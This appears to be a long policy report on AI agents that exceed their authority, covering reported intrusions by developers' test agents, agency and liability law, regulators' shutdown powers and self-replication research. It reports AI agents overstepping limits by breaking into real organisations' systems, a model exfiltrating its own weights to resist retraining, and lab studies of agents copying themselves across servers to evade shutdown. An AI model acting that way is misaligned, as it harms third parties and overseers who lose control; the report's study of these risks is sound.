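| **Anthropic's fourth case** | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

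Hugging Face caught the agents itself. In the other cases, the developer found the breach by searching old records, which takes money as well as willingness. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It is spending over $500,000 a day on a search through about 50 petabytes of data, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that its review goes back to November 2025. The known cases are a poor guide to how often agents exceed their authority, because developers that do not search will have little to report and those that do may still stay silent. OpenAI said nothing about its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki until Reuters published the story.

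Australia may make such notices compulsory. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, and CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that it plans a bill for 2027. That headline is stronger than the recommendation, which Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes as being that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. The government withheld the review's findings, so much of the public timeline comes from emails that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

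A reporting deadline would address only part of the delay. If developers had been required to give notice within 48 hours of discovering a breach, Services Australia would have heard by 14 August at the latest, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But OpenAI recorded the breach internally up to 54 days after it happened, and only better monitoring, or a duty to monitor, could have shortened that period.

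### What tests without safeguards mean for ordinary use

OpenAI and Anthropic ran all these agents without some of the safeguards on their public products. In runs that also had safeguards switched off, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%.

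Testers remove safeguards to learn what a model might do with few restraints, so their results do not mean that a customer's booking agent will exceed its authority on one trip in twelve. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold.

Nobody has shown that the same reduction would apply to the Institute's count. If it did, about one run in 1,200 would still include an unsanctioned action, and a business that ran its agent 10,000 times a day could expect about eight such runs. OpenAI measured the reduction on a hacking test, which is weak evidence about office work. Ordinary tasks give an agent less reason to attack anything, but the Medicare breach began with an ordinary research task. A firm that connects a model to its own software may also lack some of ChatGPT's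 protections.

In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Developers are better placed than most customers to run such tests, because rare faults show up only in large numbers of runs. A firm that tried an agent on 200 bookings would have about an 85% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 1,200 bookings.

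### Actual and apparent authority

When an agent exceeds its mandate, agency law can still bind the principal through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority, express or implied, comes from what the principal communicated to the agent. Apparent authority comes from what the principal showed to others, and it could bind the employer to the €340 ticket.

Suppose a travel company puts an agent on its website to handle refunds and privately instructs it to offer no more than €50. The agent promises a customer €400 for a cancelled tour. It has no actual authority to do this, but the customer cannot see the limit, and the company has presented the agent as the way to get a refund. She has a good argument that the agent had apparent authority. Her argument would be weaker if the page had carried a notice that a manager must approve anything over €50. The law firm Baker McKenzie therefore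 advises companies to review how they present an agent's authority to outsiders, as well as the permissions and credentials they give it.

An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, because software cannot agree to act for anyone. This leaves nobody to compensate the principal and complicates claims by outsiders. An employer is normally liable for an employee only when the employee has committed a wrong, and software cannot commit a legal wrong. A court therefore has to apply the rules by analogy or look directly at the conduct of the people who built, configured and ran the system.

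Under the US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court cannot reject a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable. An employer that learns about the €900 seat and still lets its employee fly in it would find it hard to disown the purchase, because a principal can approve an unauthorised act afterwards by accepting its benefits.

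Apparent authority does not help the victim of a break-in such as Hugging Face, which never relied on a belief that someone had authorised the agents. Hugging Face would need a different claim, such as negligence or a breach of computer-access law. Computer-crime laws often require intent, however, and OpenAI maintains that no human directed its agents to attack anyone.

This can leave a gap. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Medicare breach in Australia broke no current law. The Australian Federal Police gave a narrower reason for not investigating: nobody had formally reported a crime. Officials are now considering an offence of failing to prevent such conduct, which would let prosecutors focus on a company's missing precautions without having to prove that anyone there wanted the attack.

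### California's bar on the autonomy defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, enacted in 2025, prevents defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that other defences remain, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (how much of the blame belongs to someone else).

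Suppose a storage company's agent deletes a photographer's archive, and she sues both the company and the developer of the model. Neither can avoid liability by saying that the agent made the decision. The company could still argue that the files were already corrupt, and the developer that the company had switched off a step requiring a person to confirm each deletion. The photographer would also have to establish a ground for liability, such as negligence, because the statute makes neither defendant automatically liable.

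The main argument for the rule is that, without it, a company might reduce its liability by supervising its agent less, since the agent's decisions would then look more like the agent's own. The main objection is that a small business may use an agent exactly as the instructions recommend and still be unable to predict what it will do. The foreseeability defence gives that business some protection, but it also leaves a way around the statute, because a defendant who is barred from arguing that the AI acted by itself may still be allowed to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Courts will have to prevent defendants from using the second argument to make the first.

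If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, foreseeability would probably be a central dispute. OpenAI could say it had not expected agents in separate tests to work together against another company. Hugging Face could point to what OpenAI's staff saw in May and to the alert on 27 June. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent, but a negligence claim does not require malice.

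### A permission that nobody gave

Suppose the employee's flight home from Madrid is cancelled. Her booking agent may spend at most €300, and the only seat left costs €420. The firm has given the agent its travel handbook, which lets stranded staff book any economy seat without approval. The agent concludes that the exception covers this booking and buys the ticket.

A human assistant might reasonably have reached the same conclusion. Under the American Law Institute's test, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated to it. Software probably doesn't have beliefs of the kind the test assumes, so a court might ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have concluded. The handbook supports the agent's conclusion, because the employer wrote it and gave it to the agent. But the handbook refers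 to staff, while the €300 limit applied specifically to the agent. If a manager was available to approve the higher fare, the express limit should prevail. The agent's conclusion is easier to defend if it was midnight, nobody answered and the last seat was about to be sold.

The result would be different if the exception had come in an email from the airline. The airline has no power to extend the agent's authority over the employer's money, however convincing its email is.

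An agent also cannot create access consent by inferring it. Anthropic instructed its models to break into a target in a simulated environment, and the company considers it arguably reasonable that they mistook the first real systems they encountered for part of the exercise. If so, the models may have been acting within their mandate at that point. But the three organisations had not agreed to any access, so each intrusion was unauthorised from the start. If the models' inference was reasonable, more of the blame belongs to the people who wrote the instructions and left the connection open.

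An inference can also become unreasonable as evidence accumulates. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it encountered showed the year as 2026, and it never reconsidered. A careful employee with the same doubt would have stopped to ask. An agent can do this only if its operator provides someone to ask, and is more likely to if its training has not taught it that an unfinished task is always a failure. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has been expanding training that rewards models for asking or stopping safely when a task cannot be done.

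## What regulators can do to an unauthorised system

Better training may make agents more willing to stop, but a regulator can also order an agent's operators to stop it, if the regulator knows who they are. Sometimes the regulator acts because the operator never obtained a permission that the law required. More often, at least in the EU and the United States, the operator needed no permission to start, and the regulator acts because the system broke a rule or proved dangerous.

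### Nine powers and the copies already in use

| Power | Typical trigger | Effect on copies already in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Information request** | The regulator wants to check compliance or suspects a breach. | None |
| **Corrective order** | The system breaks a rule in a way that the operator can fix. | They keep running while the operator changes them. |
| **Suspension** | The risk is urgent, or the regulator needs time to investigate. | They stop until the regulator lifts the order. |
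| **Withdrawal from the market** | The operator has not fixed a serious breach. | Existing users may keep them, but nobody new can get one. |
| **Recall** | Continued use is itself dangerous. | The operator has to disable them or take them back. |
| **Blocking by app stores or networks** | The operator is abroad or ignores orders. | Installed apps usually survive removal from a store. A network block can cut them off from their servers. |
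| **Deletion of data or models** | The operator built the system with data it had no right to use. | The operator can no longer run the model, but other people's copies survive unless the order covers them. |
| **Fine** | The operator broke a rule, even if it has since stopped. | None directly |
| **Criminal prosecution** | The operator committed an offence, such as providing a licensed service without a licence. | None directly |

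Under the EU's AI Act, withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while recall means getting it back from existing ones, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider can do either in minutes if the agent runs on its own servers. If people have downloaded the agent, the provider can remove the download page just as quickly, but it can disable their copies only if it built in a way to do so remotely.

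Criminal liability usually comes from the law governing the activity, which applies whether or not AI is involved. In the UK, carrying on a regulated financial activity without authorisation is punishable by up to two years in prison. The start-up whose agent began recommending loans in September could defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable precautions. A company that had reviewed each update and taken legal advice would have a much better chance of proving this than one that had done neither.

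### How the EU deals with a system that presents a risk

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check that products follow EU rules. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* gives them the following procedure for AI systems:

1. An authority has sufficient reason to think that a system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so it evaluates the system.
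2. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The operator has at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law sets a shorter period.
3. The operator must correct all the affected systems it has supplied in the EU, including those in other countries.
4. If the operator does not do enough, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country, withdraws it or recalls it. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states.
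5. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the system uses a practice that the Act prohibits outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must restrict the system too.

If somebody objects, the Commission normally has six months from the notification to decide whether the national measure was justified.

Suppose that in 2028 a recruitment agent in Spain marks down women who took time off to have children. Once the Spanish authority finds a breach, it can have the agent corrected or taken off the Spanish market in about three weeks. But the Act sets no deadline for the evaluation in step 1, which may take much longer because the authority has to work out why the agent ranks people as it does. Employers could keep using the agent in the meantime.

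Under a different article, if a provider fails to register a high-risk system, the authority first tells it to correct this and can restrict, withdraw or recall the system if it does not. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people, the authority must require the operator to remove the danger, so registration does not protect a provider from a later order.

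Until the high-risk rules apply, little that an AI system does counts as a breach. Authorities can act against prohibited practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, and against a chatbot that does not identify itself as one. They might have no grounds for an order against an ordinary booking agent, even if it made bad bookings.

Working out which regulator is responsible can also cause delay. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents complicate the division of work between national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office supervises an agent if the same company made both the agent and the model. If a travel firm in Lyon builds an agent on another company's model, the French authorities supervise the agent and the AI Office supervises the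 model. If that agent leaks passport numbers, the two regulators may first have to establish whether the fault lies in the model or in what the travel firm built around it.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer for information, evaluate the model if the answers are not enough, and then require the developer to comply or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is the same as for providers of high-risk systems.

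A developer can still release an AI model in the EU without the Commission's approval, and the Commission can restrict it afterwards. The headline of Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, could give the impression that models now need a permit before release.

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it sent two sets of information requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked about security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. It did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal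 talks.

The AI Office's requests probably date from 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler represents model developers before the AI Office.

The Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September when asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, so it will depend less on what developers report.

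A recall would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them internally, and withdrawal and recall apply to products already available to customers. Even if the Commission had taken ChatGPT off the European market, the same agents could have kept running in OpenAI's test environment. An order to improve internal controls would be more useful in such a case, if the Commission could show that the Act's duties covered the model while it was in internal use.

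### Chinese action against unfiled services

Chinese regulators have much more experience of removing AI services, partly because a public service there can break the law just by launching without the required filing. They started with app stores. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reported that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the filing rules for generative AI took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that their apps lacked licences required under earlier rules on synthetic media, and that they should seek professional advice if they wanted to offer the apps in China.

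A year later the regulator in Chongqing acted against a reseller. Feng reports in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that a small studio with more than ten websites had been offering ChatGPT without a safety assessment. The regulator summoned the studio's representatives and told them to disable access at once. The studio had no obvious lawful way to restore the service, since Chinese rules did not allow ChatGPT on the mainland and OpenAI was about to block access from there.

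Operators who could comply often got a chance to. In November 2025, MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* reported that Shanghai's regulator had told app stores to remove 54 apps but penalised only three websites, which had refused to change. In April 2026 the national regulator, the CAC, ordered ByteDance to label AI-generated content properly on three of its services, according to AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*. The CAC also issued warnings and unspecified penalties but did not announce taking the services offline.

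The largest campaign began on 30 April 2026. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists its first target as models that had not made a required filing. On 6 July the CAC said it had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Huawei had added a filing check to its app store, so an unfiled app can now be rejected before anyone downloads it. In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported action against more than 2,400 websites and apps, this time for problems such as false information and impersonation.

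It is hard to tell from the July figure how much of this enforcement concerned missing filings, because the campaign also covered poor content filters, missing labels and corrupted training data, and the CAC did not give separate totals. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* says authorities "removed" all 14,000 products, but the word in the Chinese statement means "dealt with", which could include a warning. udn's *陸AI代理違規 官方大整頓 市場解讀商業化變現困境也是調整原因* gives the same number for agents removed in Shanghai alone, which would leave almost none for the rest of the country. The CAC did not publish how many services filed and came back.

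### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used the same power against two foreign AI companies, with different results. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, did not tell people enough about the collection and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

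On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI would have to change. ChatGPT came back on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and an age confirmation step for users. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy in the relevant period, and challenged it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became popular in Europe in January 2025. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek's owners replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, but people could reportedly still use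 the service through its website or an app they had already installed.

ChatGPT had returned to Italy within weeks, but DeepSeek did not return to the Italian app stores that quickly, and the Garante did not publish a comparable list of conditions for it. The regulator had little basis for negotiating with a company that denied operating in the country. OpenAI had blocked its own users in Italy and wanted them back, so it had reason to accept the Garante's terms. DeepSeek was later more willing to deal with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate inquiry in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its answers might be wrong.

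### US orders to delete models

The FTC has ordered companies to destroy models that they built by misusing people's data. The companies had broken US consumer law by deceiving customers or treating them unfairly. No AI licence existed, so the orders did not depend on whether the companies had one.

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company used customers' photos to develop face recognition software without their proper consent and kept photos after people closed their accounts. Under a settlement that became final in 2021, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models it had developed with customers' photos. Deleting only the photos would have let it keep what the models had learned from them.

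Ever's owner had closed the app in 2020, before the settlement, and it did not return. By then the company had renamed itself Paravision and was selling face recognition to other businesses. It said that its newest model used no data from Ever's customers. If so, the order deprived the company of an old model without stopping its business, though it did assure customers that their photos were no longer being used for face recognition.

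In 2023, the FTC banned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using face recognition for security for five years. Its system had wrongly identified shoppers as likely thieves, and staff had followed some of them around the shop or told them to leave. Rite Aid also had to delete the system's images and any algorithms built from them, and tell other companies that held copies to do the same. It closed its last shops in 2025, before the ban was due to end.

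Deletion is difficult to verify. A company can copy a model's weights in minutes, and an inspector who finds an empty folder cannot rule out a copy elsewhere. The FTC required Everalbum to confirm deletion in a sworn statement, which makes lying riskier but does not prevent it.

### When a penalty is large enough

An operator that cares only about money will compare what it gains by breaking the law with what it expects to lose. If *G* is the gain from operating unlawfully, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance of detection, the operator does better by complying when

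*p* × *F* > *G*

Dividing both sides by *F* shows that the chance of detection must exceed *G*/*F*. Suppose a company would gain €2 million by running an agent unlawfully instead of following the rules, and would have to pay €15 million if caught. The regulator then needs to catch more than 13.3% of such companies. The table keeps the gain at €2 million and varies the loss.

| What the operator loses if caught | Detection rate needed |
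|---|---|
| **A €15 million fine and the €2 million gain** | Above 11.8% |
| **A €15 million fine** | Above 13.3% |
| **A €5 million fine** | Above 40% |
| **A €1 million fine** | No rate is enough. |
| **€50,000, because it has no more money** | No rate is enough. |

In the last row, even an operator that is certain to be caught makes a net gain of €1.95 million. A higher fine would not help, because the operator could not pay it. The regulator could instead try to reduce the gain by stopping the agent early. If the €2 million comes in evenly over a year, the operator earns its first €50,000 in about nine days, so the regulator would have to stop the agent before then for the penalty to exceed the gain.

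The maximum fine overstates an operator's expected loss if regulators rarely impose it. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. Such an order adds to the expected loss only for operators with customers to lose. The Commission has shown that it will fine a large company under other digital laws. In July it fined Google €890 million for breaking its competition rules for large platforms, etailment reports.

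Fines against small operators can be low. According to Sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*, China's market regulator fined a Shanghai company 62,692.70 yuan (about $9,000) for selling access to a fake version of ChatGPT. The offence was unfair competition, so the case is only a rough guide to penalties for an unfiled service. But if the regulator caught one such company in ten, the expected fine would be about $900, which would deter only companies expecting to gain less than that.

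Raising the chance of detection may be cheaper than raising fines. The AI Office has opened a channel for engineers and other insiders to report a company anonymously. Its ordinary complaints form requires a name and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, although businesses that build on those models have their own form. A regulator can also inspect in person, as officials in Guangdong did before they removed an app that produced indecent content. MLex's *China's Guangdong province pulls AI app, tightens Internet enforcement in Q2* (2025) reports that they found the app's content review system inadequate.

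The calculation also works only if the operator knows it is breaking the law. A personnel manager who asks an office agent to rank job applicants has probably never weighed the gain against the fine. A clear warning on the agent's settings page would do more to change her behaviour than doubling the penalty.

### Operators abroad

For a foreign operator, *F* is only the amount the regulator can collect. A company with an office, a bank account or many customers in the country has something to lose there. The AI Act therefore requires many foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. This gives the regulator someone to write to, but does not guarantee that the company will pay a fine.

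If an operator has no presence in a regulator's jurisdiction, the regulator can turn to businesses that do. China had little power over OpenAI, so Chongqing's regulator acted against the studio that resold OpenAI's service. Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending users' data to China or to remove its apps from German app stores. DeepSeek did not comply, and in June 2025 she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content. Apple and Google then had to decide what to do about them.

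These measures reduce the number of new users more than they affect existing ones. A person who already has the app can keep it, and others can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Feng reports that some Chinese developers and firms used VPNs to reach unregistered AI services. A regulator may accept that some people will get round the block if its aim is to keep most people away from a risky product. But evasion matters much more if a single user could do serious damage with an agent.

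### When a service stops overnight

People who relied on a service that seemed lawful can be hurt when it disappears, even if the regulator was right to act. After Italy's order against ChatGPT, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting round blocks rose at the same time, so some of the recovery may have come from people using ChatGPT despite the order.

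Their later study of more than 36,000 programmers had more mixed results. After the block, experienced programmers did less well on routine tasks, while the output of less experienced ones improved in the short term. These programmers had been using a chatbot that helped them write code, and a firm might struggle more if it lost an agent that had been paying its suppliers.

How an agent is shut down affects what its users lose. On 4 July 2026 ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would remove the agents that users had made in their apps, Doubao and Qwen, from 15 July. udn reports that the main reason was the official campaign against prohibited functions, though the agents also used a lot of computing power and earned little. Both companies said the agents would return after changes. Doubao's users could read and save their conversations until 15 October, but Qwen's users lost access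 on the day of removal, 11 days after the announcement.

A regulator's order can give existing customers time to leave. If the only problem is a missing filing, the regulator could ban new customers at once, give existing ones a month to export their data, and then require the provider to switch the agent off if it is still unfiled. An agent that is breaking into other companies' computers has to stop immediately, whatever its users lose. A regulator can also stop one use of a system and permit another, as California did with Cruise.

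Shutting down an agent takes more care than shutting down a chatbot because the agent may be halfway through a task. If the Madrid booking agent stops after buying only the outbound flight, the employee may not discover that the return is missing until Thursday evening. Another agent could stop after paying forty of a firm's hundred invoices, leaving the firm without the only list of which ones were paid. The operator should therefore have to hand over a record of what each agent has finished, what it has promised and what it was about to do. Regulators could demand this record even when they order the agent to stop within the hour.

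## Agents for which nobody answers

An order to stop an agent within the hour is useful only if it reaches someone who can carry it out, and an ownerless agent has no identifiable person to answer for it. Some agents are ownerless only temporarily. For example, nobody answered for the agents that attacked Hugging Face until OpenAI came forward.

### Four ways to lose the owner

| Route | Example | Evidence so far |
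|---|---|---|
| **Abandoned but still paid for** | A freelancer dies, and her bank account keeps paying for the agent that answers her customers. | Firms often find forgotten agents. Fully ownerless ones are plausible but poorly documented. |
| **Anonymous operator** | Someone runs an agent under a false name and pays in cryptocurrency. | Observed |
| **Stolen or openly released weights** | Someone runs a downloaded model on hardware that its developer cannot reach. | People run open models every day. Agents on stolen copies of the most capable models are a projection. |
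| **Self-sustaining** | An agent earns or steals enough to keep itself running. | Projected. Researchers have seen parts of it in tests. |

People can abandon an agent without meaning any harm, and it takes very little technology. An agent keeps working as long as the bank keeps paying its subscription, and the bank will pay until someone cancels. A firm's forgotten agents become ownerless only if the firm dissolves and nobody takes over its affairs. Even then, most will stop when a card expires or an account runs out of money.

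An anonymous operator can be just as hard to reach. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Its operator later came forward anonymously. A victim can sometimes persuade a court to make the hosting company identify its customer, but that costs money and works only if the company knows who the customer is.

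An agent built on open weights still has an owner, because whoever runs it is its operator, but the model's developer cannot switch it off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that a developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies that other people host, and that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. A developer can also lose control by accident, as Meta did in 2023 when somebody leaked the weights of its LLaMA model about a week after Meta had offered them to selected researchers.

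### What an agent would need to support itself

An agent without an operator would need four things:

- **Computing:** a machine powerful enough to run its model, or continued use of a model on a developer's servers.
- **Money:** enough to pay for that computing, unless it takes over someone else's machine.
- **Access:** accounts with banks, cloud companies and other services, many of which ask customers to prove who they are.
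- **Persistence:** a way to keep running after faults, restarts and attempts to remove it.

An ownerless agent needs fairly little money to keep running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety group Palisade Research, puts the rent for a machine that can run a small but capable open model at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month for each copy. Such an agent has a reason to steal this money, because to earn it honestly it would have to compete with agents whose owners supply bank accounts and legal identities.

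UK AISI tests the necessary skills separately, using 20 evaluations called RepliBench. On 11 of them, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep their access afterwards.

UK AISI still thought models unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would get through all four only about 13% of the time. UK AISI reasons that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but it does not claim that a model that passes them all can.

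### Whole copies in the laboratory

Air and colleagues tested most of the sequence together in May 2026. They told models to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, in 81%. GPT-5 succeeded in none and GPT-5.4 in 33%. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they tried to install Qwen3.5, an open model. A smaller Qwen model copied itself in 33% of attempts.

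These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in about 15% of all its runs.

In a separate demonstration, the small Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

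The servers were much easier to enter than most. Each had a deliberate weakness and no other defences, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such targets to "soft jelly". He also expects a company to notice 100 gigabytes of model data crossing its network. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI, but they accept that few servers on the internet have suitable chips.

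Whether the copies spread depends on how long each one survives as well as on its success rate. If a copy makes *n* attempts before someone shuts it down, and a share *s* of them succeed, the number of copies tends to grow only when

*n* × *s* > 1

An epidemic follows the same rule, growing when each patient infects more than one other person. At a success rate of 33%, four attempts per copy would be enough to produce more than one new copy on average. At 6%, the rate for the third copy in another of the study's chains, each copy would need 17 attempts. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent might make 17 attempts within a day. Companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure that Air and colleagues cite. But finding 17 servers that are both powerful and badly protected could take far longer, and the study did not test that.

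Smaller models could run on more machines. In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The models could replicate but struggled to complete the whole process, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic thinks such models may be months away from copying themselves onto cheap household devices. In one experiment it ran a small model across 15 Android TV boxes.

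Critics object that the experiments were simplified and that the controlling model ran elsewhere, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports. If copies depend on a controlling model, switching it off disables them all. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems, and O'Reilly similarly points out that malware has copied itself for decades.

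### METR's threat model and the doubts about it

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has studied this danger since 2023. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes its early definition, which covers an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to unfamiliar problems. An agent could meet that definition without stealing its own weights. In November 2024 METR's Clymer, Wijk and Barnes set out a model of "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues' account of the danger has roughly four steps:

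1. An agent obtains weights that it can run without a developer's help.
2. It rents or takes over computing and starts copies of itself.
3. The copies do the same elsewhere, without anyone directing them.
4. Authorities have to disable every copy, because a single survivor can begin again.

The first step is hard for the most capable models, because their developers guard the weights, but easy for open-weight models. The second and third steps have worked in a laboratory against weak targets.

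A model would also need a reason to start replicating. UK AISI found no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously, but researchers have provoked attempts. Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in a comparison group. For now, replication is more likely to begin with a person who tells a model to spread and then loses track of it or disappears.

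Skill is another source of doubt. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimates that an agent would need to complete tasks that take a person weeks, whereas GPT-5 could complete tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. That comparison is out of date, because in May 2026 METR put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its tests can reliably measure, though 16 hours is still only two working days.

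Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic dropped it from the relevant thresholds in its safety policy in 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. Models' scores on replication tests were rising over the same period, so the changes are poor evidence that models cannot replicate.

### Cutting off servers, models and money

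A company can stop an agent without knowing who owns it if the company controls something the agent depends on. Cutting off access to the model is often the quickest way. An agent that relies on a developer's servers for every decision stops when the developer closes the account, wherever the rest of the software runs. This does not work on an agent that runs on its own copy of the weights.

A hosting company can switch off a rented server in minutes. It should first save a copy of the disk, which may show who set the agent up. Shutting down a hacked server is harder to justify, because its owner is a victim who may need it for other work.

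Blocking an agent's payments is a slower way to stop it, since it can run until its prepaid computing time is used up. A bank can freeze an account, and the issuers of some dollar-linked digital currencies can freeze balances. Nobody can freeze Bitcoin in an agent's own wallet, but an exchange can refuse to convert it.

Identity checks would catch some operators before they start. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. But an AI system may learn to pass such checks, one of the skills UK AISI measures. The checks would also burden honest customers, such as a student who wants one hour of computing for $1.50. Exempting small purchases would spare the student, but an operator could then split a large purchase across many accounts.

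If copies run in several countries, the authority that finds the first one has to warn authorities in the other countries. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already requires its members to keep a contact point open at all hours. A useful notice would list the known copies, the accounts used to pay for them, and anyone a sudden shutdown might hurt. It would also describe the model's files so that other hosts could search for them. China and Russia have not joined the convention, so warnings to them would have to go through another channel.

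### How police removed Emotet

Police have experience of removing software from large numbers of private computers. Their best-known case is Emotet, a botnet, meaning a network of infected computers under criminal control. It spread through spam, and its operators sold other criminals access to the machines. IBTimes' *Dangerous Malware Disrupted From Operation Months After Uninstalling Delay* lists eight countries whose authorities worked together against it. The operation had five main steps:

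1. Foreign police working with the FBI gained access to Emotet's servers. From these they identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020, including over 45,000 in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice.
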